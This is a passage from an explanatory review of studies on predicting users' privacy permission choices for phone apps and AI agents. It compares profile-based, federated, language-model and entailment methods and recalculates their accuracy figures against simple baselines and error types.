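The answers for advertising and for an unspecified purpose differed significantly from those given when no purpose was mentioned, but the answers for internal use did not. Smullen and colleagues suggest that people who see no purpose assume the app needs the data to work. Users may therefore approve requests in ordinary permission prompts that they would deny if they knew the data was for advertising.

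The researchers built between 2 and 40 profiles and used a decision tree to place each new person in one. This took two to six questions on average when the model included purposes, and three to seven when it did not. The system recommended an answer only if at least 80 percent of the profile's members agreed, and otherwise asked the user. In the example above, if Ana and Carla formed a profile, the system would make no recommendation about the weather app because they disagree.

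The following results are for a simulated user with 36 apps. The number of questions includes those needed to choose a profile.

| Questions allowed | Accuracy with purposes | Accuracy without purposes |
|---|---|---|
| about 30 | 78% | no version needed so few |
| about 40 | 83% | 80% |
| about 50 | 85% | 83% |

By these figures, the system asks no more questions with finer settings than with coarse ones and is slightly more accurate. But Smullen and colleagues' accuracy formula counts every question the user is asked as a correct answer, so the recommendations alone must have been less accurate. The simulation may also understate the number of questions. In the paper's example with 20 profiles, the system could recommend an answer in about 76 percent of cases. That would leave the user nearly 80 of the 324 settings to decide, about twice as many as in the simulation with a similar number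 of profiles.

Smullen and colleagues got their best trade-offs with 14 to 28 profiles, whereas in earlier studies Liu and colleagues got their highest score with three and Lin and colleagues used four. With very few profiles, placing a person is easy, but members of the same profile disagree so often that it seldom yields a recommendation. The 20 profiles overlapped heavily. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means clearly separate groups, they scored −0.07 with purposes and 0.03 without, so they are better understood as a convenience for prediction than as distinct types of people.

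The questions used to assign someone to a profile can be intrusive. Marital status was one of the strongest predictors in the survey. People who were divorced, widowed or had never married were more likely to deny permissions. A system that used marital status would have to collect that personal fact to protect the user's other information. Smullen and colleagues expect many users to accept this if the system uses the answers for nothing else, but they did not test whether users would.

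### Whether the user expected the request

The survey answers had no consequences, but *Enhancing User Privacy in Mobile Devices Through Prediction of Privacy Preferences* (Mendes, Cunha and colleagues, 2022) used real decisions by 93 people in Portugal, mostly young adults with technical skills. For at least a week, each participant carried a phone that showed them permission requests and enforced their answers, including denials. They answered 65,261 requests, about 700 each, and allowed 66 percent. They were also asked whether they had expected each request, given what they were doing.

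A model that treated all users alike reached an F-score of 0.81, hardly better than the 0.80 from predicting "allow" every time, which scored well because most answers were approvals. The researchers therefore preferred another measure, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen allowed request as more acceptable than a randomly chosen denied one. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and the shared model scored 0.83. Adding profiles raised the score to 0.90 without data on what the user had expected, and to 0.96 with it. The corresponding F-scores were 0.88 and 0.92.

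The difference was larger for false allows. The researchers estimated that Android's ask-on-first-use rule would have falsely allowed 15.25 percent of requests. With profiles, the predictor reduced this to 11 percent, and to 6.18 percent if it also knew whether the user had expected the request. Without profiles or that knowledge, it made more false allows than Android's rule. So grouping users made the predictor better than the existing rule, at least by this measure, which leaves out false denies.

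Knowing the user's expectation helps because it reflects circumstances the phone can't see, such as what she was trying to do. But Mendes and colleagues could not predict it accurately enough to use it, and asking her about it would interrupt her as much as asking for the decision itself. Participants also answered both questions in the same prompt, so some of the apparent benefit may come from people keeping their two answers consistent. The 11 percent is therefore the more realistic figure for a system meant to reduce interruptions.

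### Learning profiles without pooling the answers

Building profiles normally requires a server that holds every user's decisions, and possibly the user's location at the time of each one. *Prediction of Mobile App Privacy Preferences with User Profiles via Federated Learning* (Brandão, Mendes and Vilela, 2022) used the data from the same 93 participants to test whether profiles could be built without the decisions leaving users' phones.

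In their best version, each phone groups its user's answers and sends the server only the encrypted centers of those groups. The server combines the centers from all phones into shared profiles. A user can belong partly to several profiles, for example 10 percent to one, 30 percent to another and 60 percent to a third.

The system then trains a predictor by federated learning. The server sends every phone the same small neural network, and each phone trains its copy on the answers stored there. The phones send back their networks' weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the server averages them and returns the result for another round. This continues until the average stops changing or the system reaches a set number of rounds. The server never receives the answers, but researchers have shown that such exchanges can still leak information about a user's preferences.

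Profiles built with the data kept on the phones predicted about as well as profiles built on a central server, and the final model reached an F-score of 0.90 and an accuracy of 88 percent. However, Brandão and colleagues trained it on 80 percent of each participant's answers, about 560 per person, and tested it on the rest. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the model would work for someone who has just bought a phone.

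### Predicting for someone the model has never seen

Wijesekera and colleagues tested that case in their 2017 phone study. They trained the classifier on 130 participants, predicted every answer of the remaining participant, and repeated this for all 131. In a second version, they also gave the classifier the behavioral features, which are habits that a phone can record without prompting the user.

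The table shows the median percentage accuracy of both versions and of ask on first use. The last row is calculated from the study's figures for ask on install. Allowing everything matched the median participant's answers 25 percent of the time, so denying everything would have matched them 75 percent of the time.

| Method | All | Contextuals | Defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other users' answers | 66.6 | 56.2 | 86.4 |
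| Other users' answers and observed habits | 75 | 56 | 93.0 |
| Ask on first use | 84.6 | 64.5 | 93.3 |
| Deny everything | 75.0 | 55.9 | 94.0 |

For Defaulters, who nearly always give the same answer, the version with observed habits did about as well as ask on first use without any prompts. Wijesekera and colleagues consider this a promising way to avoid wearing users out. They also describe the overall 75 percent accuracy as a threefold improvement over ask on install, but denying every request would have matched it. That rule would be useless in practice because it would break many apps, yet neither version was clearly more accurate than it for any group. For Contextuals, whose answers vary, both versions were only slightly better than a coin toss.

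The profile studies look more encouraging partly because most of them used some of the user's own decisions. Smullen and colleagues tested their profiles on people who were not in the training data, but those people had to answer questions first, and their preferences were also fixed settings.

Other people's choices are probably most useful when someone who has already made a few decisions installs an unfamiliar app. The system can use her answers to find similar users, who may already have decided about that app. This can also help Defaulters, but only briefly, since the phone classifier was almost always right about them after about six of their own answers. Contextuals gain little until the system has learned from their own answers.

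Predictions are also less accurate for people who differ from the majority. Two thirds of the answers in the Portuguese data were approvals, and the model that Brandão and colleagues trained did worse for participants who denied most requests. Wrong guesses about these users are the most likely to release data they wanted to keep private.

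## How do AI agents learn from a user's past answers?

A phone predictor only has to handle a short, fixed list of permissions (LBE Privacy Guard had 12), but an AI agent can request almost anything its user has stored. Wu and colleagues put together 65 tasks that someone might give an assistant, involving 21 tools and 142 kinds of data, from Social Security numbers to fitness goals. A new task may well need a kind of data that isn't on any list.

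A classifier like the one from Berkeley has little evidence to use when a tool requests a new kind of data. It relied mainly on how often the user had denied similar requests for the same permission, and here there are no past denials to count. Collaborative filtering alone doesn't help either, because nobody else has answered the request. Wu and colleagues point out that notable earlier predictors for voice assistants covered only 15 broad data types, and that developers would have to retrain such a classifier whenever a tool requested something new.

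A language model takes requests as ordinary text, so it can handle a new data type without retraining. If a user has refused to give a shop her bank account number, the model can treat a request for her IBAN, the international form of that number, as nearly the same thing. Wu and colleagues let the model decide, while Flemings and colleagues use it only to rank data types, recipients and purposes, and leave the decision to a fixed rule.

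### Answers for an imaginary assistant

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 participants in the United States through the survey recruitment website Prolific and excluded two for invalid responses. The survey took about 18 minutes. The imaginary assistant's tasks came from eight domains: entertainment, health and fitness, smart home, travel, shopping, work, social life and finance. A language model drafted the tasks, and three of the researchers checked them.

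Each participant first answered a few questions by choosing the tools and data that the assistant would need, then answered 20 permission questions. In five of the 20, the assistant also requested data that the task did not require. Every question included a warning that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

Two of the four possible answers, "always share" and "never share", also apply to future requests, while the other two apply only once. Participants chose "always share" for 34 percent of the items and "never share" for 11 percent, so for more than half of the items they wanted the assistant to ask again. Wu and colleagues trained and tested their predictor only on the "always" and "never" answers, which left out the requests that people most wanted to decide for themselves.

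A predictor can learn from a few answers only if people are fairly consistent. In entertainment and smart home, about 85 percent of participants either allowed every item or denied every item. About half did so in work, health and social life, and between 32 and 44 percent in shopping, finance and travel.

Some of this consistency is less useful than it looks, partly because the smart-home questions involved a single tool. For entertainment, participants chose "never share" for only 3 percent of the items, so most of the consistent people simply approved everything. Most people gave mixed answers when the data was more sensitive. In finance tasks, the ten least consistent participants often refused to share Social Security and bank account numbers but shared their tax filing status or savings goals. A predictor that used only the finance category would get many of these answers wrong. Wu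 and colleagues therefore recorded the task, the tool and the data type with each answer.

Participants' answers also resembled each other. Among pairs of participants who had answered the same requests, 70 percent scored at least 60 percent on the researchers' measure of similarity. This suggested that other people's answers could help predict a user's decisions, as they had for phone permissions.

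### The language model's prompt

Wu and colleagues used o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, without training it on any of the answers. They put the user's past answers into its prompt as examples and had it judge the new request in the same way. This is in-context learning. The prompt consists of:

- a role, "permission assistant";
- a description of the user, including her age range, education and gender, how she uses AI, how much she trusts it and how much she values privacy;
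- her permission history, with the task, tool, data type and decision for each entry;
- the new request.

For the traveler from the first section, one entry might list the task as booking a flight to Lisbon, the tool as the booking tool, the data type as date of birth and the decision as "allow". The model returns a predicted answer and a confidence score. When she answers another prompt, the system only has to add an entry to her history.

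### Suggestions from similar users

In-context learning uses only the user's own answers. To learn from other people's answers as well, Wu and colleagues trained LightGCN, a collaborative filter developed for recommendation systems. It represents the answers as a network with a node for each user, a node for each request and a link for each recorded answer.

Every node has a list of numbers called an embedding. In each round, LightGCN updates a node's list by averaging the lists of the nodes linked to it. After one round, a user's list reflects the requests she has answered. After two, it also reflects the other users who answered those requests, so users with similar answers end up with similar lists, even if they have few requests in common.

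To predict an answer, the filter multiplies the user's list by the request's list, number by number, and adds up the products:

score = u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + … + uₙrₙ

If the traveler's list were (0.8, 0.1) and the request's list (0.9, 0.3), the score would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The filter predicts "allow" if the score is above a cut-off. Wu and colleagues set the cut-off so that the filter made both kinds of mistake at the same rate. The filter allowed about 17 percent of the requests users had refused and denied about 17 percent of those they had approved.

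The system then adds the filter's predictions to the language model's prompt, in the same form as the user's own answers. For example, it might add that she would deny a tax tool her Social Security number when it retrieves last year's filing. Wu and colleagues included only predictions in a range of scores where both error rates were below 5 percent, which covered 35 percent of the requests. When they included all the predictions, the combined system became less accurate.

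This seems to happen because the language model relies too much on these suggestions. It followed nearly all of the correct ones but tended to follow the incorrect ones too. A poor suggestion can therefore lead the model to misjudge a case it would have got right from the user's own history.

### Accuracy with and without a history

For the test, Wu and colleagues kept the 181 participants who had given lasting answers in at least five tasks. These participants gave 7,563 such answers, 69 percent of them approvals. The researchers divided the questions into five parts and predicted the answers in each part from those in the other four. The table shows accuracy on all requests and on only those where the system's confidence was above a strict threshold.

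| Method | Accuracy on all requests | Accuracy above the threshold | Coverage above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filter | 83.3% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| Language model | 84.4% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Both | 85.1% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Combining the methods improved overall accuracy by less than one percentage point over the language model alone, about as much as the results varied between the five parts. It also reduced false allows, which was more useful. The language model alone allowed 17.9 percent of the requests that users had refused, and the combination allowed 15.2 percent.

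To reach the 94.4 percent accuracy that Wu and colleagues emphasize, the system has to leave about three quarters of the requests to the user. An agent that needed eight items to book a trip would still ask the user about roughly six of them, on average. At this strict setting, the filter alone was slightly more accurate and covered slightly more requests. Its scores apparently predicted its mistakes better than the language model's reported confidence predicted the model's mistakes.

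However, the filter can't predict answers about data it has never encountered, which was the reason for using a language model. The test provides little evidence of how well the combined system handles new data types. The filter made a prediction for every test request, so most of the data types had probably appeared in its training data.

The amount of history mattered more than the choice of method. With no past answers, the combined system was right 66.9 percent of the time, slightly less often than if it had approved everything. The next table shows how accuracy changed as the researchers added tasks to the user's history.

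| Tasks in the history | Accuracy | Refused requests that the system allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 2 to 8 | 82.1% | 21.2% |
| 3 to 12 | 83.7% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

The ranges arise because some participants had given lasting answers in more tasks than others. Accuracy rose by 10.8 points with the first few tasks and by only 3 points between the middle of the table and the end. False allows fell more steadily, so a user who cares mainly about keeping data private would benefit from a longer history. Participants gave at least two lasting answers per task on average, plus others that applied only once.

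### Deriving a new answer from an old one

Flemings and colleagues object that nobody can check how a language model gets from a list of examples to a decision. The model's own explanation may not match how it reached the answer. When they told models to write out their reasoning before judging, in-context learning became less accurate. In 14 of the 20 mistakes they examined that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made this way, the model had treated different things as equivalent. For instance, it reasoned that a user who shares contacts with parents and close friends would also share them with housemates.

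The ARIEL system decides by entailment. An old answer entails a new one if anyone who gave the old answer would have to give the new one to be consistent. For this, ARIEL needs information about which requests ask for more than others.

ARIEL describes each request by Nissenbaum's five parameters. Before any new request arrives, a language model looks through the user's history and sorts the possible values of each parameter into levels, where level 1 is always the least worrying. The exception is the data subject, which is always the user. Data types run from the least to the most sensitive, recipients from the most to the least trusted, and senders from the most to the least authority to pass on the data. Transmission principles run from relevant purposes with strong safeguards to irrelevant purposes with none.

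In one ranking of data types that Gemini produced, level 1 was public information that isn't personal, level 4 was contact details and social connections, and level 6 was health data. The user's own answers take priority over general knowledge about what people find sensitive, which the model uses to fill gaps. For example, if a user let her parents see something that she refused to show her friends, the model has to rank her parents as more trusted.

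When a new request arrives, ARIEL looks for earlier requests that differ from it in at most one parameter. The language model assigns the two differing values to levels, and a fixed rule compares them:

- if the user allowed the earlier request, ARIEL allows the new one if its level is the same or lower;
- if she denied the earlier request, ARIEL denies the new one if its level is the same or higher.

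In the example of the bank that requests a Social Security number, suppose the ranking puts part of the number at level 3 and the full number at level 4. If the user has answered one such request before, there are four possibilities:

| Earlier request | Her answer | New request | ARIEL's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| full number | allow | partial number | allow |
| partial number | deny | full number | deny |
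| partial number | allow | full number | ask |
| full number | deny | partial number | ask |

In the last two rows, her earlier answer isn't enough to decide the new request. For instance, someone who refused to give the full number may be willing to give the last four digits.

ARIEL also asks the user if it finds no earlier request that is similar enough. Giving a bank the full number to open an account differs in recipient and purpose from giving it to a tax official to file a return, so approval of one is not evidence that the user would approve the other.

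When several earlier requests are close enough but point to different answers, ARIEL goes with the majority and asks the user only if there is a tie. This is questionable, because such a conflict means the user approved one request and refused another that was ranked as asking for less. Either the ranking is wrong or she has contradicted herself, and in both cases two approvals shouldn't outvote a refusal. Flemings and colleagues mention that ARIEL could ask the user about every conflict instead.

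### The 40.6 percent reduction in error

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two existing surveys. The first was about which data a smart-home voice assistant may pass on to family members, visitors, companies and others. The second was about whether universities may share student data, such as whether a professor may tell parents about poor grades. They used 500 participants from the first survey and 302 from the second. They used 60 of each person's answers as the permission history and predicted 10 others, which gave 5,000 and 3,020 test requests. They excluded neutral answers from the first survey and answers saying that a question made no sense from the second.

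They ran the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a user's device. For comparison, they gave the same models the 60 answers as examples in the prompt and let them reply "undetermined" if the examples were not enough.

In the main result, ARIEL reduced the error in the F-score for approvals by up to 40.6 percent in relative terms. With GPT-5 on the university survey, the score rose from 74.4 percent with in-context learning to 84.8 percent with ARIEL, so the gap to a perfect score shrank from 25.6 to 15.2 points. This gain of 10.4 points was the largest with any of the three big models.

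The two scores also cover different requests. GPT-5 with examples in its prompt decided 2,961 of the 3,020 requests, while ARIEL decided 1,603 and would have asked the user about the rest. Flemings and colleagues report how in-context learning did on just the requests that ARIEL decided, which is a fairer comparison. The table gives the F-scores for approvals as percentages.

| Survey and model | In-context learning, own choice of requests | In-context learning, only requests ARIEL decided | ARIEL | ARIEL's coverage |
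|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 76 |
| Smart home, GPT-5 | 80.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 76 |
| Smart home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.3 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 76 |
| University, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 78.7 | 84.1 | 56 |
| University, GPT-5 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 84.8 | 53 |
| University, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 53 |

Most of ARIEL's advantage with the large models came from leaving difficult requests to the user. When the two methods were compared on the same requests, ARIEL was hardly better than in-context learning in the smart-home survey and between 2 and 5 points better in the university survey. For GPT-5 on the university survey, this difference accounts for 2.8 points of ARIEL's 10.4-point advantage.

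That is still valuable, because language models are bad at recognizing such requests. GPT-5 replied "undetermined" to only 2 percent of the requests in each survey, and Gemma did so once in more than 8,000 requests. The requests that ARIEL escalated were also harder. When GPT-5 decided them from examples in the smart-home survey, its F-score for approvals was 60.4 percent, against 85.7 percent on the rest. With Gemma, ARIEL's F-score was higher than that of in-context learning by 13 points in the smart-home survey and 17 points in the university survey. ARIEL may therefore be most useful where the data and the model stay on the user's device.

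Flemings and colleagues also shortened the history from 60 answers to 20, using Gemini and the smart-home survey. The F-score for approvals fell by 3.4 percent for ARIEL and by 8.8 percent for in-context learning. ARIEL's accuracy held up because a short history is less likely to contain a close match, so it decided far fewer requests itself and asked the user more often.

Close matches were also easier to find in these surveys than they would be in practice. The survey questions combined a limited set of data types, recipients and conditions, so many differed in only one value. In the smart-home survey, the sender never varied, which may partly explain why ARIEL's coverage was higher there. If tools described their purposes in their own words, two requests would rarely match exactly in four parameters unless the requests were first translated into standard terms.

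The rule is strict, but it depends on rankings that may be wrong. Flemings and colleagues examined 20 of ARIEL's mistakes and traced 10 to the ranking, often because a value such as "housemates" appeared only once or twice in the user's history. Five came from assigning a value to the wrong level, and five from users who had contradicted themselves. ARIEL also keeps only one ranking per parameter, so it can't represent someone who considers her income more sensitive than her Social Security number when the recipient is a parent, but less sensitive when it is a friend.

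### Traceability, data needs and unfamiliar requests

The two studies used different surveys and measures, so their accuracy figures can't show which method is better. Both used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better. The practical differences between the methods are clearer.

ARIEL can show the user which earlier answer it relied on and how it ranked the two values. If it shared her calendar with a housemate because she had once shared it with a neighbor, she can see that the ranking is wrong. With Wu and colleagues' system, she could read the examples in the prompt but could not tell which of them, if any, determined the decision. A suggestion from the collaborative filter is even harder to trace because it comes from the averaged answers of other users.

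Tracing a decision helps only if the user can then correct it. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems for agent permissions and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had granted. Flemings and colleagues leave to future work an interface that would let users inspect and overrule ARIEL's decisions.

ARIEL needs no data from other users, whereas Wu and colleagues' system needs a pool of their answers to train its filter. Its prompt also includes personal details such as age, education and attitude to privacy. The system can therefore guess for someone who has never answered a request, but its accuracy is 66.9 percent, too low to be very useful. ARIEL would have to ask a new user about everything because it has no past answers to compare. Flemings and colleagues did not test ARIEL on new users. They suggest falling back on general privacy norms, which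 predicted individual answers poorly in their tests, or starting with a small set of well-chosen questions.

When an established user gets an unfamiliar request, a language model given examples of past answers will nearly always answer, even if the examples don't support one. ARIEL asks the user unless it finds a close match, so it will sometimes ask about things the user considers obvious. These unnecessary questions are preferable to unsupported answers if wrongly allowing a request is much worse than interrupting the user.

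However, ARIEL's caution doesn't protect against dishonest requests. It treats the stated recipient and purpose as true and relies on other parts of the agent to verify them. If a tool requested a passport scan for resale but gave the purpose as issuing a visa, ARIEL would match the request to the traveler's earlier approval. Wu and colleagues assume that tools may be malicious, and they propose keeping the predictor separate from the agent's language model so that a hijacked agent couldn't manipulate it directly. But they did not test the predictor against false or manipulative requests.

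### Predicting approval of actions

Both systems decide only whether an agent may share data, not whether it may take actions such as deleting a file, sending a message or making a payment. Wu and colleagues consider the risks of actions different enough to need separate treatment.

People want to know different things about an action than about a data request. The software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied based their decisions on the action's scope and risk, the task, and the agent's environment. They also cared about whether they could undo the action and reconstruct afterward what had happened. A user who let an agent delete a temporary folder yesterday has revealed little about whether it may delete a folder with the only copy of her photos. Both are deletions with the same tool, but the first is harmless and the second is permanent. A permission history for actions would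 have to record such differences, which the five parameters of an information flow don't cover.

People may also give fewer lasting answers about actions than about data. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group of participants set rules for an agent that could spend money, send or publish information, delete things and read private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of these four categories, and 114 of their 140 rules (81 percent) were "ask". In Wu and colleagues' study, participants wanted the assistant to ask again for about 55 percent of the data items. The comparison is rough because a rule covers a whole category, while an answer covers one item. But if people rarely decide in advance, a predictor for actions would have to learn mostly from one-time approvals, which Wu and colleagues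 excluded.

The same paper describes two systems that reuse a user's approvals of agents' requests but don't predict her next answer. Conleash applies an earlier approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs. Janus includes an assistant that turns a single decision into a broader rule, but in a test with simulated users, these rules did not always suit later cases. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a system that uses a user's past approvals to learn which actions she would allow.

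The closest study, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), predicts when a user will step in. Twenty people each worked with an agent to complete 20 web tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget or buying a sweater. Users could pause the agent at any point and take over. The researchers recorded 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by users.

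They then trained language models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. Each model receives the previous steps, a screenshot and a description of the current page, and the agent's proposed next action. It outputs either "ask the user" or "continue". This is close to a permission decision, because the system decides whether to involve the user in a specific action.

Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, though the models started from a very low level. The better model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, went from 23.9 to 85.3 percent. A system that never asked the user would also have been right 85.3 percent of the time, because users intervened in only about one step in seven. On interventions, the trained model had an F-score of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for asking at every step. The test included only about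 37 interventions, so even this small advantage is uncertain.

Guo and colleagues also sorted users into four groups, much like the profiles on phones. Some users rarely intervened, some intervened often, some stepped in briefly and handed control back, and some took over near the end and finished the task themselves. The researchers left out the first group, who never intervened in the data, and trained a separate model for each of the others. Each model predicted its own group best, except in the case of the group that took over late, whose data contained only 11 interventions.

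In a small trial, 16 people used an agent that asked them questions only when the model predicted they would intervene. On average, they rated it 36.8 percent higher than participants had rated the original agent, which used the same software to carry out tasks. But only four of the 16 had used both agents, and those four had volunteered to return. The trial suggests that people like well-timed questions, but it doesn't show that the model would have stopped an action they objected to.

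People in this study also stepped in for reasons mostly unrelated to permission. Some corrected a wrong click or freed an agent that was stuck in a loop, and others added a preference they had forgotten to mention, such as a brand of toothpaste. Most tasks that participants chose themselves involved looking up information, where a mistake does little harm. A user may also let an action pass because she didn't notice it, which would look the same as an approval in the data. To predict which actions a user would allow, researchers would need her explicit answers about actions with real consequences, including some that she can't undo.

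## How good are the accuracy figures once errors are counted?

The predictor that Wu and colleagues built for AI agents matched the user's answer for 85.1 percent of requests. Readers can judge that figure only if they know how well a much simpler rule would have done and what went wrong in the other 14.9 percent.

### The majority baseline

Of the 7,563 decisions in the test, 5,244 were approvals, so a system that allowed every request would have been right 69.3 percent of the time. The paper doesn't report this majority baseline. Like the counts per 1,000 requests below, it is calculated from the published numbers.

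Without any history, the predictor reached 66.9 percent accuracy, which is below this baseline. Wu and colleagues still take the result as a sign that the model can infer preferences from details such as age and attitude to privacy. With a full history, the predictor made about half as many mistakes as the baseline.

A fairer baseline for a system with a full history is to repeat each user's most frequent answer. This can't score below 69.3 percent, because it does as well as "always allow" for people who mostly approve and better for people who mostly refuse. It could score much higher. In the SmarPer phone study by Olejnik and colleagues, the most common answer overall made up only 42 percent of decisions, but repeating each user's most frequent answer was right 70 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues compare their combined system only with its two components, so it is unclear how much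 the system improves on this baseline.

### Mistakes per 1,000 requests

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but the published error rates distinguish false allows from false denies. Out of 1,000 requests with the same mix of answers as in the study, users would allow 693 and deny 307. The system allowed 15.2 percent of the requests that users denied, which gives 0.152 × 307 ≈ 47 false allows. It denied 14.8 percent of the requests that users allowed, which gives 0.148 × 693 ≈ 103 false denies. The table shows the same calculation for other settings.

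| Method | Mistakes per 1,000 requests | Questions to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 307 false allows | 0 |
| Combined system, no history | 94 false allows, 238 false denies | 0 |
| Combined system, full history | 47 false allows, 103 false denies | 0 |
| Combined system, full history, strict threshold | about 15 of both kinds together | 741 |

The system without a history is less accurate than always allowing, but it makes less than a third as many false allows. It is the better choice if a false allow is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a false deny.

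With a full history, the system's approvals are more reliable than its refusals. It allows about 637 of the 1,000 requests, and 7 percent of these approvals are mistakes. It denies about 363, and 28 percent of these refusals block something the user wanted to share.

At the strict threshold, the system decides 259 requests and gets about 15 wrong. It asks the user about the other 741, of which it would have decided about 82 percent correctly, so most of the questions are unnecessary. Asking them avoids about 135 mistakes, or one for every five to six questions. The 94.4 percent accuracy on the 259 should also be compared with the accuracy of always allowing those same requests. That might be well above 69.3 percent, because a model is often most certain about requests that nearly everyone allows.

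Some descriptions of results don't clearly separate the two kinds of mistake. In *Contextual Permission Models for Better Privacy Protection*, Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues claim an 80 percent reduction in privacy violations, but this figure includes false denies, as does the 75 percent in the abstract of the 2018 phone study.

### Ten requests in a row

An agent may make many requests during one task, and a single mistake can spoil the task. If each decision has a 0.851 probability of matching the user's wishes and mistakes are independent, the chance that ten decisions all match is 0.851¹⁰, or about 20 percent.

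Mistakes are probably not independent, because some users are much easier to predict than others. If the system predicts a user's decisions with 97.6 percent accuracy, the chance of getting ten decisions right is 78 percent. At 69.7 percent accuracy, it is under 3 percent. Requests within a task also resemble each other, so a system that misjudges one request for a passport number may misjudge the next. When mistakes cluster like this, more than the estimated 20 percent of tasks go through without a mistake, but the tasks that do go wrong tend to contain several.

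### Answers that the test left out

These counts leave out the roughly 55 percent of items for which participants wanted the assistant to ask again, so the system has never had an example of a request that the user wants to decide each time. A low confidence score might identify such requests, but the test doesn't show whether it would. If the system passed all of them to the user and applied the strict threshold to the rest, it would decide only about 12 percent of requests by itself.

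If the researchers had counted "share but ask next time" as approval of the current request, the majority baseline would probably have been higher. With one-time and lasting approvals combined, participants agreed to share about 73 percent or more of the required items for every tool, and over 80 percent for most tools.

### Users and data with the most mistakes

Accuracy averaged 97.6 percent for the fifth of users whom the system predicted best and 69.7 percent for the fifth it predicted worst. The lower figure is about the same as the majority baseline for the whole group.

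Part of this gap is due to chance. The test had only about 42 decisions per user, so even if every user were equally predictable, at 85 percent, the luckiest fifth would average about 93 percent and the unluckiest fifth about 77 percent. The rest of the gap probably reflects real differences between users. The worst-predicted users had shorter histories, with answers from an average of 9.4 tasks compared with 11.7 for the best-predicted, and their answers tended to vary more between areas of life. One user shared data for smart-home, travel and health tasks but refused for social, finance and shopping tasks. The system was right about this person 49 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues suspect that it applied what it had learned in one group of tasks to the other.

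The best- and worst-predicted users did not differ significantly in how much they trusted AI, how often they used it or how concerned they were about privacy, so a questionnaire on these points is unlikely to identify in advance the users the system will predict poorly. False allows were also spread unevenly across users. The system made none for 37 percent of them, but for about half it allowed more than 10 percent of the requests they had refused.

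Accuracy varied even more between kinds of data:

| Data type | Accuracy | Approved requests that the system denied |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness goals | 100% | 0% |
| Driver's license number | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| Personal identification numbers | 61.9% | 72.2% |
| Payment method details | 59.1% | 87.5% |

The figures for single data types are rough, since the 7,563 decisions average only about 53 for each of the 142 types. But they show a consistent pattern in which the system usually refused to share payment details and identity numbers, even for users who would have shared them. For the traveler, the agent might find a suitable flight and then be unable to pay for it. Judging by how much participants' answers differed, about 63 percent of the answers on payment details were refusals, so always refusing to share them would have been slightly more accurate than the system.

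The system was too permissive with some other data. It allowed 28.6 percent of refused requests for employment details and for travel history. In social tasks, it allowed 23.3 percent of refused requests, the highest rate of any area. An overall accuracy figure combines these false allows with the blocked payments, although they need opposite corrections. Wu and colleagues suggest making no predictions for data types on which users disagree, and always letting the user decide.

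### When to allow, deny or ask

The cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.25 in the first section follow from a general rule. Let A be the loss from a false allow, D the loss from a false deny and Q the loss from interrupting the user. If the user would allow the request with probability p, the expected loss is A(1 − p) for allowing it, Dp for denying it and Q for asking, assuming the user answers correctly. The system should allow if p is above 1 − Q/A, deny if p is below Q/D, and ask in between. If Q is greater than AD/(A + D), there is no range in which asking is best, so the system should never ask and should allow the request only if p is above A/(A + D).

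Suppose a false allow has a penalty of 10, a false deny 2 and an interruption 1. If p is the probability that the user would approve a request, the system should allow when p is above 0.9, deny when it is below 0.5 and ask in between. At p = 0.8, the expected penalty is 2 for allowing, 1.6 for denying and 1 for asking, so the system should ask. If the user is driving and the penalty for an interruption rises to 2, denying has the lowest expected penalty, even though the user would probably have approved.

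With the same penalties, the system's mistakes per 1,000 requests add up to 47 × 10 + 103 × 2 = 676 when it decides everything. At the strict threshold, the questions alone add up to 741, so deciding everything has the lower total. But if both kinds of mistake are twice as bad, the total for deciding everything is 1,352, while the total for the strict threshold is at most 741 + 15 × 20 = 1,041. The published results can't show which setting is better without an estimate of these penalties.

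The rule also requires accurate probabilities. When the language model in Wu and colleagues' study worked without the collaborative filter, 89.9 percent of its decisions above a confidence threshold of 0.90 were right. If its confidence scores had been accurate, at least 90 percent would have been right, so the model may have been slightly overconfident.

Olejnik and colleagues also weighted mistakes by size. In one of their measures, allowing a request the user had denied and denying a request the user had allowed each counted twice as much as giving the app less precise data. The measure therefore did not treat a disclosure as worse than a blocked function. Their design for SmarPer would let users choose which of these mistakes they are more willing to tolerate.

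### Why phone and agent scores can't be ranked

The Berkeley phone classifier reached 96.8 percent accuracy and the agent predictor 85.1 percent, but this doesn't show that phone permissions are easier to predict or that the phone method is better. The studies differed in what they asked people, what happened after a denial and how they averaged the results:

| Study | Requests | Effect of a denial | Share denied | Accuracy |
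|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wijesekera and colleagues, 2017 | real | none | 60% | 96.8%, median user |
| Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018 | real | app loses access | 24% | 90.2%, median user |
| Olejnik and colleagues, 2017 | real | app loses access | 31%, plus 27% obfuscated | 80%, mean across users |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | imagined | none | 31% of lasting answers | 85.1%, all decisions |

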